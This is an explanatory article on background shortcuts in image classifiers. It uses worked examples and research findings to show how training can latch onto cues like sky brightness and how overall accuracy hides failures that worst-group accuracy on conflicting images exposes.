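# Background shortcuts in image classifiers: how overall accuracy hides them and how contrast changes expose them

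## What a background shortcut is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "helicopter" or "airliner", "malignant" or "benign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on labelled examples until the program's answers match the labels. Because the rule for choosing a label comes from training rather than from an engineer, it may differ from the one the developers had in mind. A classifier has learned a background shortcut when its answer depends on what surrounds the object, such as the brightness of the sky behind an aircraft. Its answers stay correct only while objects appear with the same kinds of surroundings as in the training pictures.

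### Training, testing and overall accuracy

Developers usually gather one collection of labelled images and split it at random. They train the classifier on one part, the training set, and use the rest, the test set, to check how well it labels images it was not trained on. Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly.

Splitting the collection into training and test images exposes a network that has only memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a pattern found throughout the collection. If every helicopter in the collection hovers against a bright sky, a classifier that relies on the sky will score as well on the test set as one that relies on the rotor. The training and test sets come from the same distribution. The images the model is later used on may not, for example if they come from another camera or hospital, or were taken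 in winter. Such a difference between the developers' collection and the images in use is called a distribution shift.

### Pictures as numbers

A computer stores a picture as a grid of small squares, or pixels. In a common greyscale format, each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour picture has three such numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network receives only these numbers. The brightness of a picture or region is the average of its pixel values. Contrast is how widely the values are spread, so a picture made up of similar greys has low contrast. Both depend on the equipment as well as the scene. One camera may store a hangar wall at around 180 and another may store the same wall at 120, because their exposure, contrast settings and tone processing differ.

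Suppose a collection holds 500 photographs of helicopters in flight and 500 of airliners on the ground. The background pixel values average 210 behind every helicopter and 80 behind every airliner. A classifier that answers "helicopter" whenever the background average is above 145 labels all 1,000 pictures correctly without using the rotors or wings. If a second camera halves every pixel value, the sky averages 105 and the tarmac 40. Both are below the threshold, so the classifier always answers "airliner" and overall accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A person would still have little trouble telling the aircraft apart in the dimmer photographs.

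A background cue is any property of the image outside the object that helps predict the label, such as the brightness of the sky in this example. Object evidence consists of the properties of the object that the classifier is meant to use, such as rotors and wings. An image is aligned if its background cue points to the correct label, as with a helicopter against the sky, and conflicting if the cue points to a wrong label, as with a helicopter parked on dark tarmac.

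### What makes a rule a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on test images from the same distribution, but fails when conditions change, because it does not rest on the intended evidence. They distinguish shortcuts from three other kinds of rule. Many conceivable rules fail even on the training images. Overfitted rules work on the training images but fail on test images from the same distribution. Other rules work on both sets and keep working when the images change in a systematic way.

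Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small three-layer network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the experimenters removed the link between location and label. At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), or using location. No score on test pictures with the same arrangement could have shown which one the network used. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this location shortcut. Which rule a network learns therefore depends on its design and on the tendency of training to favour simple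 cues, as well as on the data.

They also concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". A folder of labelled pictures doesn't specify that a classifier should use shape rather than location.

Researchers often call such a model a Clever Hans, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to answer arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's small involuntary movements and answered correctly only when he could see someone who knew the answer.

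### A correlation, a rule and a failure

It takes separate evidence to show that the background correlates with the label, that the model uses the background, and that the model fails because of the background. It is easy to infer the later claims from the earlier ones without that evidence.

The correlation is a property of the images, so anyone can measure it without training a network. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation spurious when it ties the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task. It distinguishes correlations that hold in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water than landbirds, from those that come from how people collected the pictures, such as a photographer's signature appearing only on the waterbird images. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, instead requires a spurious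 attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects such definitions, arguing that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. The objection seems right for backgrounds, since the sky predicts the label perfectly in the invented aircraft collection.

A network trained on images of cows on grass could learn to detect cows by detecting grass, but it could also learn to recognize the animal. Testing whether it relies on the grass requires images that show cows without grass or grass without cows. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that misclassify a cow on a beach, and one that described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The hillside is stronger evidence because the picture contained no animal to misread.

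Failure depends on the conditions as well as the model. A classifier that relies on the brightness of the sky makes no extra mistakes while helicopters keep appearing against bright skies. A classifier can also fail under new conditions without having taken any shortcut. For example, lowering a photograph's contrast may make a thin rotor blade nearly the same grey as the sky behind it, which weakens the evidence from the object itself. A fall in accuracy under changed contrast is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the classifier uses a background shortcut.

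### The network that was said to detect tanks

The best-known example of a brightness shortcut is a story that is probably untrue. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, told a version of it in a 2011 video. In his version, a research institution in the United States trained a perceptron, an early form of neural network, to distinguish photographs of a forest with camouflaged tanks from photographs without them. After a little training it made no mistakes. A few hours later the researchers found that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron was only measuring the total amount of light.

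The computer scientist Edward Fredkin believed that the story began with him. In a 2013 email to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier, where a speaker presented a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said at the meeting that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't mention in the email whether anyone tested this.

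The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected several dozen tellings and looked for an original source but found none. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the giveaway was cloud, shadow, time of day or film processing. For example, the tanks are in sunshine in Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 version and under cloud in Yudkowsky's 2008 version. The closest real research Gwern could identify is an early-1960s project in which Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall classified aerial photographs of tanks. Kanal later remembered it as successful enough that the US Army classified the final reports, and an earlier report describes a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the images. Gwern concludes that the event probably never happened, and that Fredkin's question turned into a finding as people retold it.

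That reconstruction is a conjecture, and the lack of a source doesn't prove that no laboratory ever made the mistake. But Minsky named no institution, date or researcher. Fredkin noticed a correlation in the pictures and proposed that the network was using it. The proof that the network used it, and the network's failure, appear only in the legend.

Gwern quotes the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich on a documented case, a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, so the patterns identified the class. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but an attribution map, which scores how much each image region contributed to a prediction, showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich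 advised randomising the order of photography even without knowing what problem this might prevent.

Gwern also doubts that a modern network would fall for average brightness. Developers commonly standardise pixel values before training, brighten and darken training images at random, and start from networks already trained on large and varied collections, whose filters respond to edges and shapes. These are good reasons to doubt the legend's exact failure, but they don't rule out every shortcut based on brightness. Standardising often means subtracting one average computed over the whole training set, which leaves a bright photograph brighter than a dim one. Even when developers standardise each picture separately, a background that was lighter than its object stays lighter, and a network could still use that difference.

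### When the background is legitimate evidence

Background cues can be legitimate evidence of what an object is. People use surroundings to identify partly hidden objects, and *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, gives the example of a wheel that is hard to identify alone but easy once the rest of the car is in view. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against dismissing every link between object and background as spurious. In their examples, the background can be critical (the owners standing beside a particular dog), helpful, uninformative or misleading. The misleading case is a cheetah in South Africa after a snowfall, which a classifier might take for a snow leopard.

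Backgrounds carry information about the objects in them. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs and placed them on black, white or noise backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points, a pattern that held across 35 models. When only the scene was left, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among a thousand labels. Some of the loss on plain backgrounds may occur because a cut-out on black looks unusual, so the drop does not measure the effect of context alone. Context does not always help. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that LLaVA, a model that processes both images and text, correctly identified objects in 62% of full scenes but in 71% of images with the background masked out. Another model, InternVL,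 did better with the background present.

Researchers give different reasons for treating reliance on a correlation, such as that between background and class, as a fault. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to find out why correlations were called spurious. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation would not generalise to new data. Another, given in 36%, was that it was irrelevant to the task. Bell and Wang find both reasons underspecified. Researchers in image classification tend to assume that backgrounds are irrelevant without defining relevance. No correlation holds under every possible distribution, so a demand for generalisation means little unless it specifies the conditions under which the correlation must hold.

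Reliance on the background is a fault if the correlation will not hold where the classifier is used. It can be hard to tell whether it will, as with skin cancer classifiers. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes press coverage of one that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Gwern asks whether this would reduce accuracy in practice, since dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring. The ruler reflects a doctor's judgement in a clinic where only suspicious lesions are measured, but relying on it would mislead the classifier in a clinic that photographs every mole beside a ruler, or in a phone app for patients who don't own one. Even when a correlation holds on average, there are exceptions, like the cheetah in the snow, and whether those errors are tolerable depends on their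 consequences.

Background brightness is harder to justify as legitimate evidence than most context. Helicopters tend to appear against the sky, and that will probably still be true next year. But a sky brightness of 210 depends on the camera and its settings, so a change of camera can alter it even when everything in the scene stays the same.

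## How training settles on background brightness

A network's weights, its adjustable numbers, hold no information about the task when training begins. Gradient descent, the usual training method, scores the network's current answers with a formula called the loss, computes which small change to each weight would lower the loss fastest, and makes that change. It repeats these steps, often many thousands of times. The procedure doesn't distinguish the rotor from the sky, so whichever cue lowers the loss fastest gets the largest weight first, and that cue is often a large, uniform background.

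### The first step

In an invented example, a classifier uses two features to distinguish helicopters (label y = +1) from airliners (y = −1). The background feature is +3 for bright sky and −3 for dark tarmac, and its sign matches y in 95% of the training images. The object feature summarises the rotors and wings and always equals y. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score s, and predicts "helicopter" if s is positive.

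The logistic loss, a standard choice, is log(1 + e^(−ys)) for each image. It is close to zero when s is large and has the right sign, and it keeps growing as s moves further in the wrong direction. The gradient, which is the slope of the average loss as the weights change, is the average over all images of −yx / (1 + e^(ys)), where x is the image's features. Both weights are zero before training, so s is zero and the denominator is 2 for every image. The gradient is then −½E[yx], where E[yx] is the average of label times feature.

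For the background that average is 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7, and for the object it is 1. One step of size 1 against the gradient therefore gives the background a weight of 1.35 and the object a weight of 0.5. A helicopter against the sky scores 4.05 + 0.5 = 4.55 and is classified correctly. A helicopter on tarmac scores −4.05 + 0.5 = −3.55 and is classified as an airliner. The classifier gets every conflicting image wrong, so its training accuracy is 95%, although the object feature alone would have given 100%.

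The first step gives the background more weight because it is three times as large, even though it is less reliable. In a photograph, size comes mostly from the number of pixels. A background that fills 80% of a 224 × 224 picture covers about 40,000 pixels, and under a bright sky they are all bright. The weights on those pixels all move in the same direction, and the effects add up. For gradient descent, 10,000 identical pixels are equivalent to a single pixel with values 100 times as large (the square root of their number). A rotor covers few pixels, and they fall in different places in different pictures.

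### What longer training does

After the first step, the aligned images have almost no influence because the classifier already gets them right by a wide margin. Conflicting images make up only 5% of the collection but account for more than four fifths of the next change in the object weight. The second step lowers the background weight to 1.23 and raises the object weight to 0.56. If the step size stays the same, the classifier starts getting the conflicting images right at the 23rd step. Training accuracy stays at 95% until then.

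If training goes on indefinitely, the weights keep growing, but their ratio approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap. This classifier has the same direction as the shortest pair of weights that gives every image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Aligned images require 3w_b + w_o ≥ 1, where w_b is the background weight and w_o the object weight. Conflicting images require −3w_b + w_o ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives w_o ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is w_b = 0 and w_o = 1, which means the classifier no longer uses the background. The share of conflicting images does not change this end point, though training would reach it more slowly if only one image in a thousand conflicted.

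When a collection has no conflicting images, like the invented one of 500 helicopters in the sky and 500 airliners on the ground, only the condition for aligned images remains, and the shortest solution is (0.3, 0.1). A conflicting image seen after training then scores −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 and is misclassified. More training cannot fix this, because every step changes the two weights in the same three-to-one ratio.

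### Why real networks keep the cue

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this same arrangement, in which the object feature always matches the label and the background matches it with some probability. They point out that the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background here, yet real classifiers rely on backgrounds even when shape identifies the object perfectly. They reproduced this reliance with a linear classifier trained to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digit images alone were enough to separate the classes. They added one number to each image to imitate a background colour, and reversed its link to the label at test time. The more strongly that number correlated with the label in training, the worse the maximum-margin classifier did on the test.

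Reliance on the background is easy to explain when the object evidence is noisy, as when rotors blur or wings run out of the frame. Suppose the object feature were right in 90% of images and the background in 95%, with independent errors. When the two disagreed, the background would be right 68% of the time, so even an ideal learner would follow it. Training longer or on more such images would not remove this dependence.

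Training can also end too soon. Developers commonly stop when accuracy on held-out images no longer rises, and in the example that accuracy would stay at 95% for 22 steps. A developer who stopped at the fifteenth would have a classifier that fails on every conflicting image. The rarer the conflicting images are, the less they affect the weights, an effect Nagarajan and colleagues call a statistical skew.

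Large networks can also deal with exceptions by memorising them. A photograph contains thousands of accidental details, such as a particular cloud or scratch, that identify it uniquely. Suppose the example has 100 training images, 95 aligned and 5 conflicting, and each has an extra feature of size 10 that no other image has. The maximum-margin weights for background and object are then about 0.21 each. The classifier gets all 100 training images right, using the extra features to correct the five exceptions. A new photograph of a helicopter on tarmac has no memorised detail to correct its score of 0.21 − 0.64 = −0.43, so the classifier gets it wrong. This solution has a smaller squared length than the object-only rule (0.21 instead of 1) because memorising five exceptions takes less weight than giving up a cue that helps with the other 95. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew.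 A classifier can therefore reach 100% training accuracy while still relying on the background.

### Simple cues and available cues

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory and traces one proof of this bias, by Shah and colleagues, to the same product of label and feature, yx, that set the first step above. For a simple cue, yx has the same sign in every image, so the pushes on the weight add up, whereas for a complicated cue the sign varies and the pushes cancel. Suppose a rotor blade is lighter than its surroundings in half the helicopter pictures and darker in the other half, and that airliner pictures show no blade at all. The blade identifies the helicopter perfectly, yet the average of yx at that pixel is zero. The network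 can use sky brightness from the first step, but it has to build a detector for "lighter or darker" before it can use the blade.

Şirin and colleagues also describe gradient starvation, a term coined by Pezeshki and colleagues, in which a strong cue reduces how much the network learns from other cues. In the worked example, an aligned image has only about 2% of its original influence on the weights after one step, so the network then learns little about rotors from it.

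A cue can therefore be easy to use without being the most reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Availability depends on the cue's size, how many times the input repeats it, and how much processing it takes to recover. They built artificial data from two cues, fixed the predictivity of the intended one at 90%, and made the other less predictive but more available. Networks relied mainly on the less predictive cue when its advantage in availability was large enough, and deeper networks relied on it more strongly.

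The same happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture and used the colour of each shape as a cue to the label. ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, leaned towards the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs waterbirds and landbirds with water and land backgrounds, models relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted rose when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or took out the background's colour. Since they changed one property at a time, this is good evidence that a background's extent and colour contribute to the dependence, as well as its correlation with the label.

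Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly free of this bias. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that availability affects a network with ReLU units, the most common nonlinear kind, but not a linear network. These results describe the end of training, whereas in the worked example the size of the background decided a linear classifier's first step. Their artificial classes overlapped, so conflicting cases were plentiful. When a linear classifier trains to the end on such data, tripling a feature divides its weight by three and leaves every answer unchanged. Size determines which cue a linear classifier picks up first, and it also affects the end result when conflicting images are missing or the classifier can memorise them.

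Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, add that even linear networks can keep a shortcut after training converges if most images share it. They model the training images as clusters, with large clusters for aligned images and small ones for conflicting images. Under a squared-error loss, with cluster centres at right angles, the final weight on a cluster's direction is πμ / (σ² + πμ²), where π is the cluster's share of the images, μ is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the variance within clusters. For example, if μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, a cluster holding 95% of the images gets a weight of 0.66 and one holding 5% gets 0.09. If σ² = 0, both get 1. The proof by Hermann and colleagues assumes small variance, but Lim and colleagues argue that real images are too scattered for that assumption.

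In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) trained two models on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the class, and the deeper model lost more accuracy on ordinary digits. A 56-layer network scored 99.90% on coloured test digits and 38.41% on ordinary ones, while a simple linear model scored 97.04% and 61.73%. The 56-layer network could read the shapes, since it reached 99.62% when trained on ordinary digits.

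Training first finds the cue that sets a class apart most clearly, whether that cue is coarse or fine. It therefore finds background brightness first only when brightness differs between the classes more clearly than anything else does. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, made artificial pictures in which one class differed from the others in how finely its patterns varied. The network learned that class first in all four versions of the experiment, including one in which the class contained only the finest patterns. With photographs, zebras, whose images are unusually rich in medium and fine detail, were among the first classes it learned.

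### Removing mean brightness from the images

Wang and colleagues describe an image by frequency, as a sum of wave patterns that range from slow changes across the whole frame (low frequencies) to fine stripes and checks (high frequencies). The zero-frequency pattern is flat, and its strength is proportional to the average pixel value. Mean brightness is therefore the lowest-frequency component of an image, and an experimenter can remove it without changing the other components.

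Şirin and colleagues did this for six kinds of image in which fine texture matters more than the outline of an object: microscope images of tissue, fabrics, ground surfaces, AI-generated pictures, galaxies and satellite views. For comparison, they used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small object photographs. They removed frequencies from lowest to highest in both the training and test images, and trained a new network at each stage. In a separate test, they deleted one frequency band at a time from the test images alone to see how much accuracy depended on each band.

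The networks depended most on the lowest few bands. Removing these from all the images raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10% for tissue, fabrics, ground surfaces and AI-generated pictures. It lowered accuracy by about 1% for galaxies and satellite views, and raised it by 0.6% for CIFAR-10. The first band contains only the mean brightness of each colour channel. For ground surfaces, deleting this band raised the average accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, from 69% to 76% over six training settings, and deleting more bands added less than one percentage point. Şirin and colleagues had already standardised the images with the mean and standard deviation of the whole training set, so this common precaution had not removed the brightness cue. The gain was less consistent in a small vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and relates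 them to one another. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 61%, but in one of the six settings accuracy fell from 60% to 54%.

Artificial fog, which mostly disturbs low frequencies, lowered accuracy by as much as 70% in networks trained on unaltered images. Blur, which affects fine detail, did little harm. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%, but accuracy stayed well below that for clear images because fog also disturbs some fine detail. For galaxies and satellite views, accuracy averaged over fog, blur and a warping distortion rose by 3% to 7%. Şirin and colleagues also used NICO++, a collection of photographs of animals and objects in six settings such as grass, water and dim light. When they trained on four settings and tested on a fifth, removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one test and 4% in another.

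Removing low frequencies affected large pretrained models differently. Şirin and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and trained only a final layer on top. On ground surfaces, removing low frequencies improved the accuracy of DINOv2 (86 million weights) by up to 1.5% on ordinary images and 4% on corrupted ones. DINOv3, which is about ten times as large, was unaffected at first and then declined. CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and text, lost accuracy sharply. Of two models specialised for tissue images, Hibou-L held steady at about 90%, while CONCH, which was also trained on images and text, fell sharply. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on tissue images without low frequencies reached 88%, compared with CONCH's 82% on unaltered images. Şirin and colleagues conclude that CLIP and CONCH are heavily biased towards low frequencies. Another possibility is that images without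 low frequencies differ too much from the two models' pretraining data, and their fixed weights could not adapt.

It is less clear that the cue is the background. Şirin and colleagues state that low frequencies "are background features, such as shading or camera effects", but they did not test this. Objects have low frequencies too. If a helicopter with an average pixel value of 60 fills a tenth of the frame and the sky behind it averages 210, the mean of the whole picture is 195, and a paler helicopter would raise it. A close-up of gravel or a slice of tissue may have no background at all, so its mean brightness comes from the material the network has to identify. For CIFAR-10, Şirin and colleagues themselves say that low frequencies carry the overall shape of the object, and accuracy there dropped steeply once they had removed more than six bands. The fabric photographs show models wearing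 the garments, so they do contain backgrounds, but removing low frequencies did not help either vision transformer. To find out whether the cue comes from the background or the object, an experimenter would have to change the brightness of one and leave the other alone.

Their definition of a shortcut also differs from Geirhos and colleagues' definition, because it requires that removing the low frequencies improve accuracy on ordinary test images. Removing a background shortcut in the usual sense would lower accuracy on those images or leave it unchanged, since the shortcut works there. The gain on ground surfaces looks more like overfitting to brightness. The experiments do establish that networks can rely heavily on mean brightness even when the same picture contains better evidence.

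### Planted cues and their reliability

Experimenters who plant a cue themselves know where it comes from. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, planted cues in four standard image sets. In one version they put a small white patch in a different place for each class, and in another they altered the pixel intensity of one region according to the class. In the patch version, accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the patch and much lower on those without it. The drop was smallest for convolutional networks and largest for vision transformers. The intensity version is closer to background brightness, but Suhail and colleagues give no separate figures for it. They also contradict themselves about which transformers did worst. In the abstract they name those without positional encodings (numbers that mark each image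 patch's position), but in the results section they name those with them.

Larger training steps increased reliance on the cue. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) report that longer training also increased this reliance in an earlier version with only the white patch. This agrees with the margin calculation, because the patch was always in the right place for its class, so the training images contained no conflicts.

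A cue can also cover the whole image. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a test that tints every training image in a colour specific to its class and then measures accuracy on untinted images. A transformer that processes only selected patches appeared to do better on this test than a standard one. However, the tint colours the object as well as the background, so the test measures reliance on overall colour.

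In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how reliable a planted cue must be before a network depends on it. They laid one of ten faint textures over each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often the texture matched the class. With ten classes, a 10% match is chance. The table shows their results for a final layer trained on fixed image features, averaged over seven kinds of features.

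| Training images whose texture matches the class | Accuracy on matching test images | Accuracy on conflicting images | Conflicting images classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 100%, degraded images | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy on conflicting images falls slowly as texture matches class in more of the training images, then collapses when the match becomes perfect. The two-feature example shows the same sharp difference between a collection with some exceptions and one with none. Degrading the training images did not help, because the texture still predicted the class. The exact figures may not apply to brightness, since they were measured with texture.

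When Park and colleagues trained whole networks, dependence on the texture developed sooner. With a 75% match, accuracy on conflicting images was 8.8%, compared with 30.5% when the texture was uninformative. They then trained the networks further on images whose texture strongly predicted the class. After one pass, accuracy on conflicting images fell from 30.5% to 4.7% for the networks that had started with an uninformative texture. After 48 passes, every network classified every conflicting image by its texture. Starting from a network that doesn't rely on the background, as many developers do, may therefore give little protection if the background predicts the label in their own images.

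## Why the overall accuracy figure does not show the dependence

Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, whatever the image. When the background predicts the correct label in nearly all test images, a classifier can misclassify most of the others and lose only a few percentage points of accuracy.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Let q be the share of conflicting images in the test set. Then

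overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on aligned images + q × accuracy on conflicting images.

In an invented example, 95% of the test images are aligned, so the conflicting share q is 0.05. Model S relies on the background shortcut and gets 99% of the aligned images right but only 20% of the conflicting ones. Model O relies on object evidence and gets 94% of each group right. Overall, S scores 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 20% = 95.05% and O scores 94%, so a developer who chooses by overall accuracy picks S. If only half the images seen in deployment are aligned, S falls to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 20% = 59.5%, while O stays at 94%.

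S is 74 points less accurate than O on conflicting images, but this lowers its overall accuracy relative to O by only 3.7 points. Its five-point lead on aligned images raises it by 4.75 points. S has the higher overall accuracy whenever fewer than about 6.3% of the images conflict.

High overall accuracy sets a minimum for accuracy on conflicting images, but often a very low one. If overall accuracy is A and the share of conflicting images is q, the minimum is (A − (1 − q)) / q, which occurs when the model gets every aligned image right. With 5% conflicting images, the minimum is 80% at an overall accuracy of 99%, but zero at 95%. With 1% conflicting images, it is zero even at 99%.

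A low score on conflicting images also does not prove that a model uses the background. Helicopters parked on tarmac may be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as rotors that are folded or partly hidden behind vehicles.

### Why a random split does not help

A random split gives the test set nearly the same mix of images as the training set. Suppose a collection holds 5,000 aircraft photographs, 250 of them conflicting, and the developer sets aside 1,000 at random for testing. On average, the test set will contain 50 conflicting photographs, and about 95% of splits will give between 38 and 62. The expected share of conflicting photographs stays at 5% even if the developer repeats the split and averages the scores, or collects ten times as many photographs in the same way.

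Geirhos and colleagues compare this problem to an experiment in which rats appeared to navigate a maze by telling subtle colours apart. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and they could no longer navigate the maze once the experimenters controlled for odour. More trials in the same maze would only have reinforced the wrong conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues suggest a rule adapted from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its score.

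Developers who choose a network's settings by its accuracy on held-out images from the same collection can favour the background cue again.

### Few conflicting images, wide margins

A developer who knows about the cue can report accuracy on conflicting images separately, but a random test set contains few of them. With 50 conflicting images, model S would get about 10 right, or 20%. The usual 95% margin for a proportion p measured on n images is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or about 11 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula during training to judge whether a drop in the worst group's accuracy is larger than chance would explain.

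S's overall accuracy on all 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so it looks far more trustworthy than its accuracy on the conflicting images. A larger test set drawn in the same way would make the developer more likely to choose S, because chance would be less likely to hide its one-point lead over O. To reduce the margin on conflicting images to three points, the developer would need about 680 of them, which would require drawing nearly 14,000 test images at random. It would usually be easier to photograph helicopters on tarmac.

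When only one image in a thousand conflicts, a random test set of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none at all.

### Worst-group accuracy and Waterbirds

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups of images defined by label and background. The aircraft example has four groups: helicopters against sky, helicopters on tarmac, airliners against sky and airliners on tarmac. Model S has a worst-group accuracy of at most 20% and model O has 94%, so a developer who selects by this measure picks O.

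Much of the research on this measure uses the Waterbirds benchmark, which comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Each image combines a bird from one photograph collection with a land or water background from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, according to Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images, so only about 240 training images show a bird on the opposite background.

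Because the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set, Dharmasiri and colleagues computed average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training images. This is the weighted sum above with four terms instead of two. They trained classifiers on small subsets of the training images and found that average accuracy stayed high as the subsets shrank, while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. When they used various methods to choose 10% of the images, classifiers with similar average accuracy differed widely in worst-group accuracy.

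In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training reached about 60% accuracy on the minority groups of Waterbirds. Group DRO, which trains the network to reduce its loss on whichever group has the highest loss, reached 83% when every training image had a group label.

Published results include a pair of methods that differ in the same way as models S and O. Garg and colleagues list an average accuracy of 92.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 90.7% for group DRO. Just train twice, which retrains a network with extra weight on the images that a first network got wrong, has a higher average accuracy (93.3%) but a lower worst-group accuracy (86.7%). The two measures sometimes agree, as with a method that retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of images and had higher average (96.7%) and worst-group (92.1%) accuracy than the other two methods.

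Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels. These are easy to get in Waterbirds, because the researchers chose each background, but Dharmasiri and colleagues note that group labels are often unavailable, ambiguous or expensive. Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels for its training images, but it still uses them on validation images to choose its settings. Background brightness is harder to label because it has no natural categories. A developer has to separate the object from the background, measure the background's brightness, and decide where "dark" ends and "bright" begins. If the network depends on some other cue, such as colour, grouping by brightness may put aligned and conflicting images in the same group and hide the failure again.

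Small groups also make the measure noisy, and taking the lowest of several noisy scores biases it downwards. Suppose the 50 conflicting aircraft photographs are 25 helicopters and 25 airliners. Model O is right 94% of the time in every group, but in about a third of such test sets, at least one of these two groups would score 88% or lower by chance.

Even a precise worst-group figure applies only to the kinds of images in the groups. If one camera took every test photograph, the results for all four aircraft groups show only how the classifier performs with that camera. A network that recognises rotors by their dark pixel values could score 94% in every group and still fail when a second camera stores rotors as mid-grey. Grouping the photographs by camera as well would reveal this, but only for cameras the developer has, and it would make each group smaller. If four cameras contributed equally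 to the 50 conflicting photographs, the accuracy measured for each camera on those photographs would have a margin of error of about 22 points.

Researchers have measured such failures within groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a version of Waterbirds in which the minority group contains a different mix of bird species at test time. One training method, PDE, had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the proposed method on the original images, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines changes in how strongly a record's source is linked to its label. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on data like the training data did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy after such a change. Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate relation,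 but the size of the change predicted worst-group accuracy after it well.

### Equal scores, different models

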